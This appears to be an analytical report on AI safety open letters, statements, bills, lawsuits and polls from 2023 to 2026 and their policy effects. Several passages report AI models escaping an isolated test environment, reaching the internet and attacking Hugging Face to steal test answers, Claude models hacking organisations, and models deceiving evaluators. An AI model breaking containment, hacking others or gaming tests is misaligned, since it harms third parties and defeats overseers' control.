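The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urges governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". A red line here is an internationally agreed prohibition on a particular use or behaviour of AI. The journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the call on 22 September 2025 at a United Nations meeting in New York. The French Center for AI Safety organised the call with The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

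More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed the call by its launch, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The totals later passed 300 people and 90 organisations. The organisers accept only signatories "of significant standing or achievement" and review each one, so the list falls between an open letter and an expert statement. Signatories include Hinton, Bengio, several former presidents and Jennifer Doudna, who in 2019 had preferred strict regulation to a moratorium on editing embryos. Senior company staff also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's head of information security Jason Clinton. Z.ai, a Chinese developer of language models, signed as an organisation.

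The organisers have left open what governments should prohibit, although their call looks like the top rung of the ladder. They say the campaign doesn't focus on endorsing specific red lines, which scientists and diplomats will have to define. Their examples differ enormously in what they would require of governments. One is a rule against giving AI systems authority to launch nuclear weapons, a principle on which the United States and China already agree. Another would forbid using AI with superhuman powers of persuasion to manipulate large populations, and governments could enforce that only if they first agreed on how to test persuasiveness.

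eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* points out that the signatories demand no concrete next steps, and only suggest routes that might end in a treaty. A treaty with the nuclear rule and nothing else would arguably satisfy the wording, though hardly the people who signed it. Most of the examples are narrow prohibitions of the kind that Kurzweil called "fine-grained" relinquishment, so a signature on this call is weak evidence that someone wants AI development as a whole to go more slowly.

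### The Statement on Superintelligence

A month later, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which names the technology it would prohibit. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They would lift it only once there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed safely and keep control, and the public strongly supported the work. As with mirror bacteria, the prohibition would cover something that doesn't exist yet, but several rich companies have announced that they are trying to build superintelligence.

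The signatories disagree about what they signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, quotes Russell as saying, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He considers it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls the same text "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasts it with the temporary pause of 2023. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, also said that experts want to ban superintelligence.

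Taken literally, the statement describes a moratorium, but its conditions are so demanding that it belongs near the top of the ladder. In 1974, Paul Berg and his colleagues asked biologists to wait until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. The signatories of 2025 want a favorable evaluation that most scientists accept, and they also want public approval. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that a scientific consensus exists, or how much public support counts as strong. Someone who expects both conditions to be met within ten years can sign the same sentence as someone who expects they never will be, though in practice they are asking for different things.

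The number of signatures is uncertain. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 in its newsletter soon after the launch. One copy of the statement's page lists 71,390, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute lists 134,015 in an index of its open letters, which may be a more recent figure. Nearly all of the signatories are members of the public.

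Prominent signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Russell, five Nobel laureates and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Prince Harry also signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama. No head of an AI company had signed by the end of that October.

In March 2026 a quite different coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of shared principles for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its website displays the logos of 42 organisations. A few, including the Future of Life Institute, work on AI, but most are civil organisations with wider concerns. These include trade unions (the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA), religious bodies such as the Congress of Christian Leaders, family groups such as Parents RISE! and political watchdogs such as Common Cause.

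The declaration is relevant to public buy-in, one of the two conditions in the October statement, because unions and churches have millions of members whom politicians want to please. It adds nothing to the evidence about what scientists think, because a teachers' union has no special knowledge of whether engineers can control a superintelligent machine.

### Company staff ask for a way to slow down

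On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous cyberattack had hit its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how OpenAI had put the models in an isolated environment to test their hacking skills. The models broke out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations since April.

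On 28 July, while this was in the news, staff of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable models. One version of the statement has 1,171 names, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher total the next day. The signatories include Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety Anca Dragan. Amodei is the only chief executive among the twenty people the organisers list first.

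The signatories begin with the automation of AI research, which the leading companies believe may be close. AI systems that design their own successors might improve faster than people can understand or control them. Society might then need time to deal with the risks, but each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Joy described much the same problem in 2000 as an outside observer, but these signatories face the pressure themselves. They want the American government to help by supporting work with other countries on the technical and political tools that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

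The AI companies' staff do not specify the tools they want. According to Nolan, companies want neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying that a slowdown was happening and holding every company to the same rules, and some experts have nuclear arms control in mind. The closest precedent is probably the 1958 Geneva meeting on detecting nuclear tests, which Eisenhower followed at once with a conditional halt to testing. The staff are asking for something like the Geneva experts' work but have not asked for a halt.

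Journalists and campaigners missed this distinction almost at once. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported that the staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the staff had argued that development "must be deliberately paced", but they had written only that society "may need the option". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the staff, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

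That is surely true of many signatories but not all. In a comment published beside the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. The text commits its signatories to the fourth rung, preparing the means to slow down, and some would go further.

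The comments are personal, and a company's staff can disagree with its head. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, published an essay at about the same time arguing for optimism. He considered it dangerous to believe that AI is so risky that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe.

More than 200 participants in an assembly of Nobel laureates adopted a declaration that called for a ban on AI in nuclear decisions and for efforts to make a coordinated slowdown possible. It was announced in Rome on 16 July (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). The idea of preparing for a slowdown without yet starting one therefore had support outside the companies too.

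On 30 July a coalition of policy and safety organisations wrote to President Trump about the OpenAI breach, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) called a "warning shot". MeriTalk reports that the coalition asked for oversight through an independent investigation of the breach and a rules-based process for assessing the risks of advanced systems. More than 50 companies instead argued, in a letter that Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang shared on 24 July, that American leadership in AI depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They didn't mention slowing down, but widespread open-weight models would make any slowdown harder to enforce, because developers have very little control over a model once other people have downloaded it.

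### The intelligence explosion paper and the containment letter

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a paper through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy at the University of Cambridge. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, lists Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz among the authors. They wrote in a personal capacity. They define an intelligence explosion as a process in which AI systems automate AI research and compress years of progress into months or less.

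They support the warning with figures from inside the industry. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few per cent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year. They say some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. They add that a single company could eventually run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

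The authors call their extrapolations tentative, so the dates deserve little weight. The Anthropic figures are much better as evidence that automation has started. The authors fear that society will fail to keep up, that people will lose control of AI systems and that checks on power will weaken. They want governments to prepare now, because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". That puts the paper near *Pacing the Frontier* on the ladder. Far fewer people put their names to it, but it sets out a full argument with data that critics can check.

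About 400 scientists from 34 countries made a more immediate request on 13 October. David Lie of the University of Toronto told Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, that the drafters had first talked to people in both AI and computer security. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the signatories want an international body to set standards for containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment, and to keep a registry of serious incidents that would eventually be made public. Developers would at first isolate advanced models from outside networks and accept independent oversight. The signatories want anyone who develops or tests models capable of cyberattacks to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work on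 formal rules.

Nearly 70 of the signatories, about a sixth, were Canadian. Canada has far fewer than a sixth of the world's AI scientists, so the total partly reflects whom the drafters knew.

These requests for oversight are a rung below *Pacing the Frontier* because the ladder ranks measures by how far they would eventually restrict a technology. In the short run, though, they would require bigger changes from the companies. If the American government funded research on ways to slow down, OpenAI could carry on as before. If OpenAI accepted the containment standards, it would immediately have to change how it tests its models.

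LeCun did not sign this letter either. Reuters reports that he considers the recent security incidents mainly engineering failures, not evidence of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. That view would be a good reason to refuse a statement about extinction, but it is a strange reason to refuse the containment letter, because engineers in other industries use common standards and public registries of accidents to reduce such failures. His long-standing opposition to regulating AI research would explain his absence better.

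### From a dated pause to standing capacity

| Date | Text | Main request | Rung | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Letter on research priorities | More research on robust and beneficial AI | Fund safety research | Over 8,000 |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | No training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Pause for a time | Over 30,000 |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Voice concern | Several hundred |
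| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | International agreement on prohibitions still to be defined | Prohibit (narrowly) | Over 300 people and 90 organisations |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Prohibit (conditionally) | 71,390 or 134,015 |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Tools for slowing down | Prepare the means to slow down | About 1,200 company staff |
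| September 2026 | Intelligence explosion paper | Government preparation | Prepare the means to slow down | Over 20 authors |
| October 2026 | Containment letter | Standards, an incident registry and an international body | Impose oversight | About 400 |

The requests in the table follow no single trend over time, because different groups made them. The Future of Life Institute first asked for research, then for a pause, and then for a conditional prohibition. Company leaders and senior staff started at the table's lowest level in May 2023, when they signed the sentence about extinction, which only expressed a concern. They had reached the fourth level by July 2026, when more than a thousand people in the industry asked a government to help develop a way to slow or stop AI development. The two groups still disagree about whether anyone should stop now.

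Part of the often-noted shift in warnings from outside academics to company insiders comes from academics taking jobs in industry. Dragan and the computer security researcher Dawn Song were both Berkeley professors when they signed the extinction statement in 2023. When they signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Dragan was a vice-president at Google and Song was one at Meta. Their later signatures show that they remained concerned after joining the industry, but do not add to the number of people expressing concern.

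The change in what company staff will sign comes largely from the difference between asking for a pause and asking for the ability to pause. The letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months, starting immediately, so anyone who signed it had to believe that the danger already justified one. People who disagree about when to slow down, or whether it will ever be necessary, can all want the ability to do it. That ability would also answer Max More's objection to Joy, that a partial halt disarms the responsible and leaves the work to the careless, provided that the tools could really detect a company or country that kept going.

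*Pacing the Frontier* does not say what would have to happen before anyone used the brake, or who would decide.

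## What the statements on artificial intelligence have changed in policy

Governments have acted on some of the milder requests in these statements and ignored the stronger ones. They have held summits, founded institutes and appointed task forces, but none has ordered a general pause in AI development or prohibited superintelligence. Even the milder steps are hard to credit to the statements, because politicians had other reasons to act, namely ChatGPT in 2023 and security breaches and an election campaign in 2026.

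### From the 2023 letters to Bletchley Park

The March 2023 pause letter mainly asked for a six-month pause, but no AI company announced one. Musk, who signed the letter, incorporated a competing AI company, xAI, that same month.

Some legislators nevertheless took the letter seriously. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published a reply. They disagreed with the letter's more alarmist passages but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. They asked President Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, to convene a summit on powerful AI.

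Britain hosted a summit on AI at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its government had started work on AI before either of that year's letters. In mid-March it announced a task force on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Its white paper on AI regulation, published a week after the pause letter, proposed a light touch and gave little space to extreme risks. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. Six days later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction, which all three men had signed. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June.

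Von der Leyen quoted the statement in her State of the Union address that September. Sunak quoted it in a speech a week before the summit, but added that people need not lose sleep over the risk.

The signatories named no specific measure, so it is almost too easy to say that officials did what they wanted. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a long list of interventions "dilutes the message", according to Columbia Journalism Review. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which is broadly consistent with the statement. They did not agree to a pause or to licences, but they supported an international scientific report, which Bengio chaired. Britain also turned its task force into an institute that tests AI models.

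The summit would probably have happened without the statement. Eight days is very little time to conceive an international summit, and the company heads had already made their case to Sunak in private. ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release in November 2022, so any government would have wanted an AI policy. But ChatGPT was already famous in March, when the white paper said so little about catastrophe. Both letters, Hinton's departure from Google and the meeting with Sunak came after that paper was drafted and before the summit. ChatGPT's popularity probably explains why Britain wanted an AI summit, but the warnings, public and private, better explain why ministers discussed catastrophic risk there and not mainly jobs or copyright.

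In the United States, President Biden issued an executive order two days before the summit. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above a set amount of computation, the measure the pause letter had suggested as a proxy for capability. The order partly matched what the letter had called for, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued.

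### Washington's answer to the company staff

The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wanted the United States to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI down, but Trump has shown little interest. In September, Amodei published an essay warning about AI, and several other industry leaders called for slowing it down. Trump replied that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence".

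Trump responded to the public anxiety on 29 September by signing a voluntary accord with Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies had already done or promised some of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding". On the day he signed it, he also promised that the government would not limit AI development.

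Trump also issued an executive order with the accord. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Within a week Trump had named four officials to lead what he calls the Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it had commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

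The accord matches only a small part of the 2023 pause letter, its request for independent audits, and comes three and a half years later. It hardly matches the July statement. The closest thing to international work on pacing is a channel for handling AI incidents, which the United States and China agreed to set up when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. But Trump told reporters that he had not wanted to do anything, "because we're leading". His attitude also makes it very unlikely that governments will agree on red lines by the end of 2026, which the signatories of the Global Call had hoped for.

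### Two bills in Congress

The strongest proposal by far is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

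The bill resembles the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, but its ban is stricter, because the statement's signatories would lift theirs once scientists and the public were satisfied. The pause is closer to the one in the 2023 letter, but it would end when a condition is met rather than on a set date. The sponsors also want to ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Read literally, this definition might ban models that companies already sell, since researchers have caught some of them deceiving evaluators in tests.

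There is good evidence that warnings influenced Sanders. He argued that if the industry's leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", it is irresponsible to let them continue. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we shouldn't be playing such games". However, Sanders relied more on what insiders had said about their own work than on any list of signatures.

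Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

On the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a milder bill, which would create an AI Safety Board with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. A single senator can block a bill under that procedure, and Ted Cruz did. He said that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he was working on another bill about catastrophic risk with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat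 Amy Klobuchar, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Warner's bill has a lot in common with the containment letter that 400 scientists published in October, including incident reporting. But the bill came two weeks before the letter, so the letter can't have caused it.

### Brussels, a lawsuit and the companies themselves

The European Union replied to the scientists' letter, but the reply did not match what the letter asked for. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the AI Act is already sufficient to deal with the risks of rogue AI.

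Virkkunen has a point, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks, protect their models and report serious incidents to the authorities. But it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which is the stage that worried the scientists. According to Nolan, one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The Act also can do little about a test in California of a model that nobody plans to sell in Europe.

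On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite as evidence warnings signed by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. The case has only just begun.

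Company leaders have begun to discuss limits among themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", but also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the AI companies would agree on a limit and could exceed it only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. This begins to supply a condition for slowing development, which *Pacing the Frontier* left out.

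Their suggested measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a far more powerful system.

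Pachocki and several of Anthropic's founders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so the proposals continue the discussion its signatories started. They are still only proposals, and neither company has committed to stopping at any particular level.

### Statements, incidents and votes

The company staff published their statement less than two weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems. Anything officials did in the autumn came after both, so the dates alone can't show which one mattered. The same difficulty arose in 2014, when laboratory accidents came just before the statement on dangerous pathogens.

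The content of the measures suggests that safety incidents did more than the statement to shape what officials were willing to consider. What Trump and the companies agreed in September, and what Warner proposed, almost entirely address failures like the breach, in which models were not kept inside a test environment. The natural remedies for such failures are better containment, audits and incident reports. Senator Andy Kim, who spoke for Warner's bill, also pointed to the safety incidents that companies had disclosed. The staff were worried about AI systems that design their successors too fast for people to follow, which would naturally call for a way to slow everyone down. The Sanders–Casar bill is the main exception to this pattern, and it has the least support in Congress.

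The breach probably helped gather signatures and certainly helped attract attention, but the statement's argument doesn't depend on it. Nolan notes that Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI research deliberately.

The American government had also restricted AI models before either event. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials thought it had similar capabilities. Officials imposed these restrictions, the most forceful of the year, because of what particular models could do, and no open letter prompted them.

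Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. In September, during the campaign, some House Democrats had asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Voters' complaints were often more local, and many opposed data centres near their houses. At the meeting that produced the accord, Trump announced that the companies would help pay for local schools or reduce energy costs. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong legislation had become much more likely. Such legislation would still need Trump's signature. If Congress passes a law in 2027, the change of majority will be a more obvious cause than any statement.

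### Polls as a mandate

Campaigners like to publish a poll at about the same time as an expert statement, because the statement can suggest that a danger is real but can't show that voters would accept the remedy. The Future of Life Institute released a poll on 19 October 2025, three days before it launched the Statement on Superintelligence. Of the 2,000 American adults surveyed, 64% wanted companies to wait for proof of safety and control before building superhuman AI, or never to build it. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), calls the public's preference for strong oversight "a clear mandate". The institute published the poll as its own work and names no other funder.

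The poll closely matches the statement. The signatories demand scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in", and the institute reports that most Americans are not "bought in" and want to wait for scientific agreement. The poll's headline figure also combines two different opinions, which the institute reports separately for expert-level AI, a less advanced kind. For that kind, 40% wanted a halt until scientists could show that it was safe, and 17% wanted nobody ever to develop it. A politician could cite only the smaller group in support of a permanent ban.

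In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal, before its sponsors had released the text. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, and that 63% of Republicans supported it. The same article quotes researchers who had left AI companies in alarm, and Sanders's remark that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. The article does not identify who paid for the poll.

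Neither figure shows what people would choose if they had a milder option. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that studies public opinion on AI, tested this in June 2026 with 1,007 likely voters. It offered them pairs of policies for the most advanced AI, each with the strongest objection attached. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results:

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
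|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| A ban or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The ban would have covered systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Its support fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. About two-thirds of the people who chose the ban over no regulation apparently wanted some kind of rule, and the ban was the only one offered. Similarly, a ban on local data centres won 57% against data centres with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% against data centres with safeguards.

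The format of a question can affect the answers as much as the alternative it offers. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. That position is close to the temporary ban that only 21% chose over standards. Respondents can agree with a statement without giving up anything else they want, as a forced choice requires. The 68% support for the Sanders–Casar proposal was also measured without a competing option, and it would probably shrink if pollsters offered Warner's bill as the alternative.

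The institute designed and ran the survey itself, with respondents from the commercial panel company Cint, and its report does not name the institute's donors. People who join online panels may differ from other voters, and the institute did the fieldwork before the Hugging Face breach. Even so, the survey is the most useful of the three polls for a legislator because it compares policies that Congress might pass. Its results are much stronger evidence of a mandate for oversight than of a mandate for prohibition.

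If expert warnings shape these opinions, the polls are not really independent of the statements. The best experiment on the subject tested news headlines rather than the statements themselves. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed 10,800 people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned respondents more in any case. Alarming news can therefore change opinion, at least for the length of a survey. The experiment does not show whether a famous scientist's signature adds anything, or whether worried readers go on to support a pause.

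### The suspicion that warnings serve the companies

Many critics think that AI companies benefit from warning about their own products. Some call the warnings advertising, because a machine that could end the world sounds powerful and a company that worries about it sounds responsible. The warnings may also distract people from harms the companies already cause. When the extinction statement appeared in 2023, the computational linguist Emily Bender compared its industry signatories to the villains in *Scooby-Doo*, who shout about a monster to hide what they are doing. She had in mind data theft, energy use, bias and the pollution of public information.

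The other version is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Suppose that a licence costs $20 million a year to obtain and keep. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend all of it. An established company could therefore welcome a licence that looks like a burden. Altman proposed licensing to the US Senate in May 2023, when OpenAI was already among the companies best able to pay.

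The companies seem to like talking about regulation but dislike being subject to it. There is less support for the complaint that they want rules to burden start-ups. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California safety bill that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, and so would have spared nearly all their smaller rivals. Companies trying to burden start-ups would probably not have fought these measures. The voluntary accord of September 2026 also fits a preference for talking about regulation over being regulated. Senator Brian Schatz asked that day why companies heading for the biggest stock market flotations in history would put safety ahead of their share price.

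But many of the people who warn about AI have no interest in advertising it. Bengio and Russell are academics. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". Jonathan Richard Schwarz left Google DeepMind and turned down offers from other AI companies because the concentration of power worried him. The employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill support a measure that could make some of their employers' plans a crime, which would be an unlikely way to advertise those companies.

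The warnings have also become a liability for the companies. Sanders quotes them as a reason to halt development, and the plaintiffs in San Francisco quote them to a judge. Executives may not have foreseen this in 2023, so it doesn't prove that they were sincere then. But they kept issuing warnings in 2026, when these consequences were already visible, which makes the theory that the warnings are advertising less convincing for that year.

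John Mecklin is the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945. He told Columbia Journalism Review that the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously and start devising ways to manage them. The motive behind a warning does not affect whether the danger exists, but it matters more when choosing a remedy, because a company that is right about the danger may still recommend the rules that cost it least. Legislators can guard against this by applying strict rules only above a high threshold of computing power or spending, which exempts start-ups and leaves the largest companies to bear the compliance costs.

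## What a signature does and does not show

Some people sign an open letter without wanting what it asks for, although those who cite the letter usually assume that every signatory does. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Over the following weeks, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of its signatories why they had signed, as work for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their paper, *Why They're Worried*, reports that hardly any of them had expected a pause and some had not wanted one.

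### Why people signed the pause letter

The two students wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses they could find, and to nearly all the early signatories at MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a reply rate of 26%. They spoke to 21 signatories and gave people with less time a written questionnaire. Everyone they interviewed approved how the paper represented them.

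The Future of Life Institute had directly approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures before publishing the letter, so these early signatories were probably better informed than most who signed later. Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample is tiny and biased, but the direction of the bias is unclear. Committed supporters may have been keener to talk, but so may people who wanted to explain that they didn't really agree with the text.

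Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted that a pause was the right step. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter evoke. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the letter's request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. But James Koppel, a software researcher who also signed, thought that nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4, because even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be too high.

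Most of these signatories wanted to draw attention to their concerns. In a summary for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Struckman and Kupiec report that some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down or to get regulators to act faster, while others wanted the public to notice. The researcher Joe Kwon said he would be happy with such side effects even if the moratorium failed.

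Every signatory the students heard from thought that companies were developing AI too fast, and none would have left AI entirely to the free market. This agreement supports concern and some oversight, which are much weaker positions than a call for a pause. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document. He had weighed it up and found that on average it matched his beliefs.

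Signatories in other fields behave similarly. In *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era*, the Stanford epidemiologist Ioannidis (2020) cites a survey he co-wrote of scientists who had signed a call to abandon "statistical significance", the customary threshold for treating a result as real. Several had not read the text before it was published, many disagreed with several of its points, and most had done recent work that contradicted it.

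### Breadth against content

Organisers can get more signatures by removing whatever potential signatories object to, but readers then learn less from each signature. Imagine 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 want an immediate pause. If organisers demand a pause, they might attract 80 of those 200 and another 40 people who, like Vardi, sign for some other reason. If they ask only for the means to pause, they might attract the same 80 and 160 others. The milder text gets twice as many signatures, 240 instead of 120, but the share of signatories who want a pause falls from two-thirds to one-third, and readers can't tell from the names alone which signatories those are.

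*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by staff of AI companies, is mild for a text of this kind because its signatories ask only for the means to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, endorses the statement and explains how its wording widened its appeal. The organisers asked for groundwork rather than action, wrote "pace" where others had written "pause" or "shutdown", and didn't spell out the threat to human survival. Mowshowitz thinks they would have lost signatories by saying more. He may be right, but apparently nobody tested this by circulating a blunter version.

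Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could end humanity, calls the statement progress but objects to its vagueness. He suspects that the phrase "address emerging risks" will make readers think of models that break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's had just done, while some signatories mean that machines might replace humanity. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also prefers that version but thinks that many signatories would not have signed a statement containing the word "stop".

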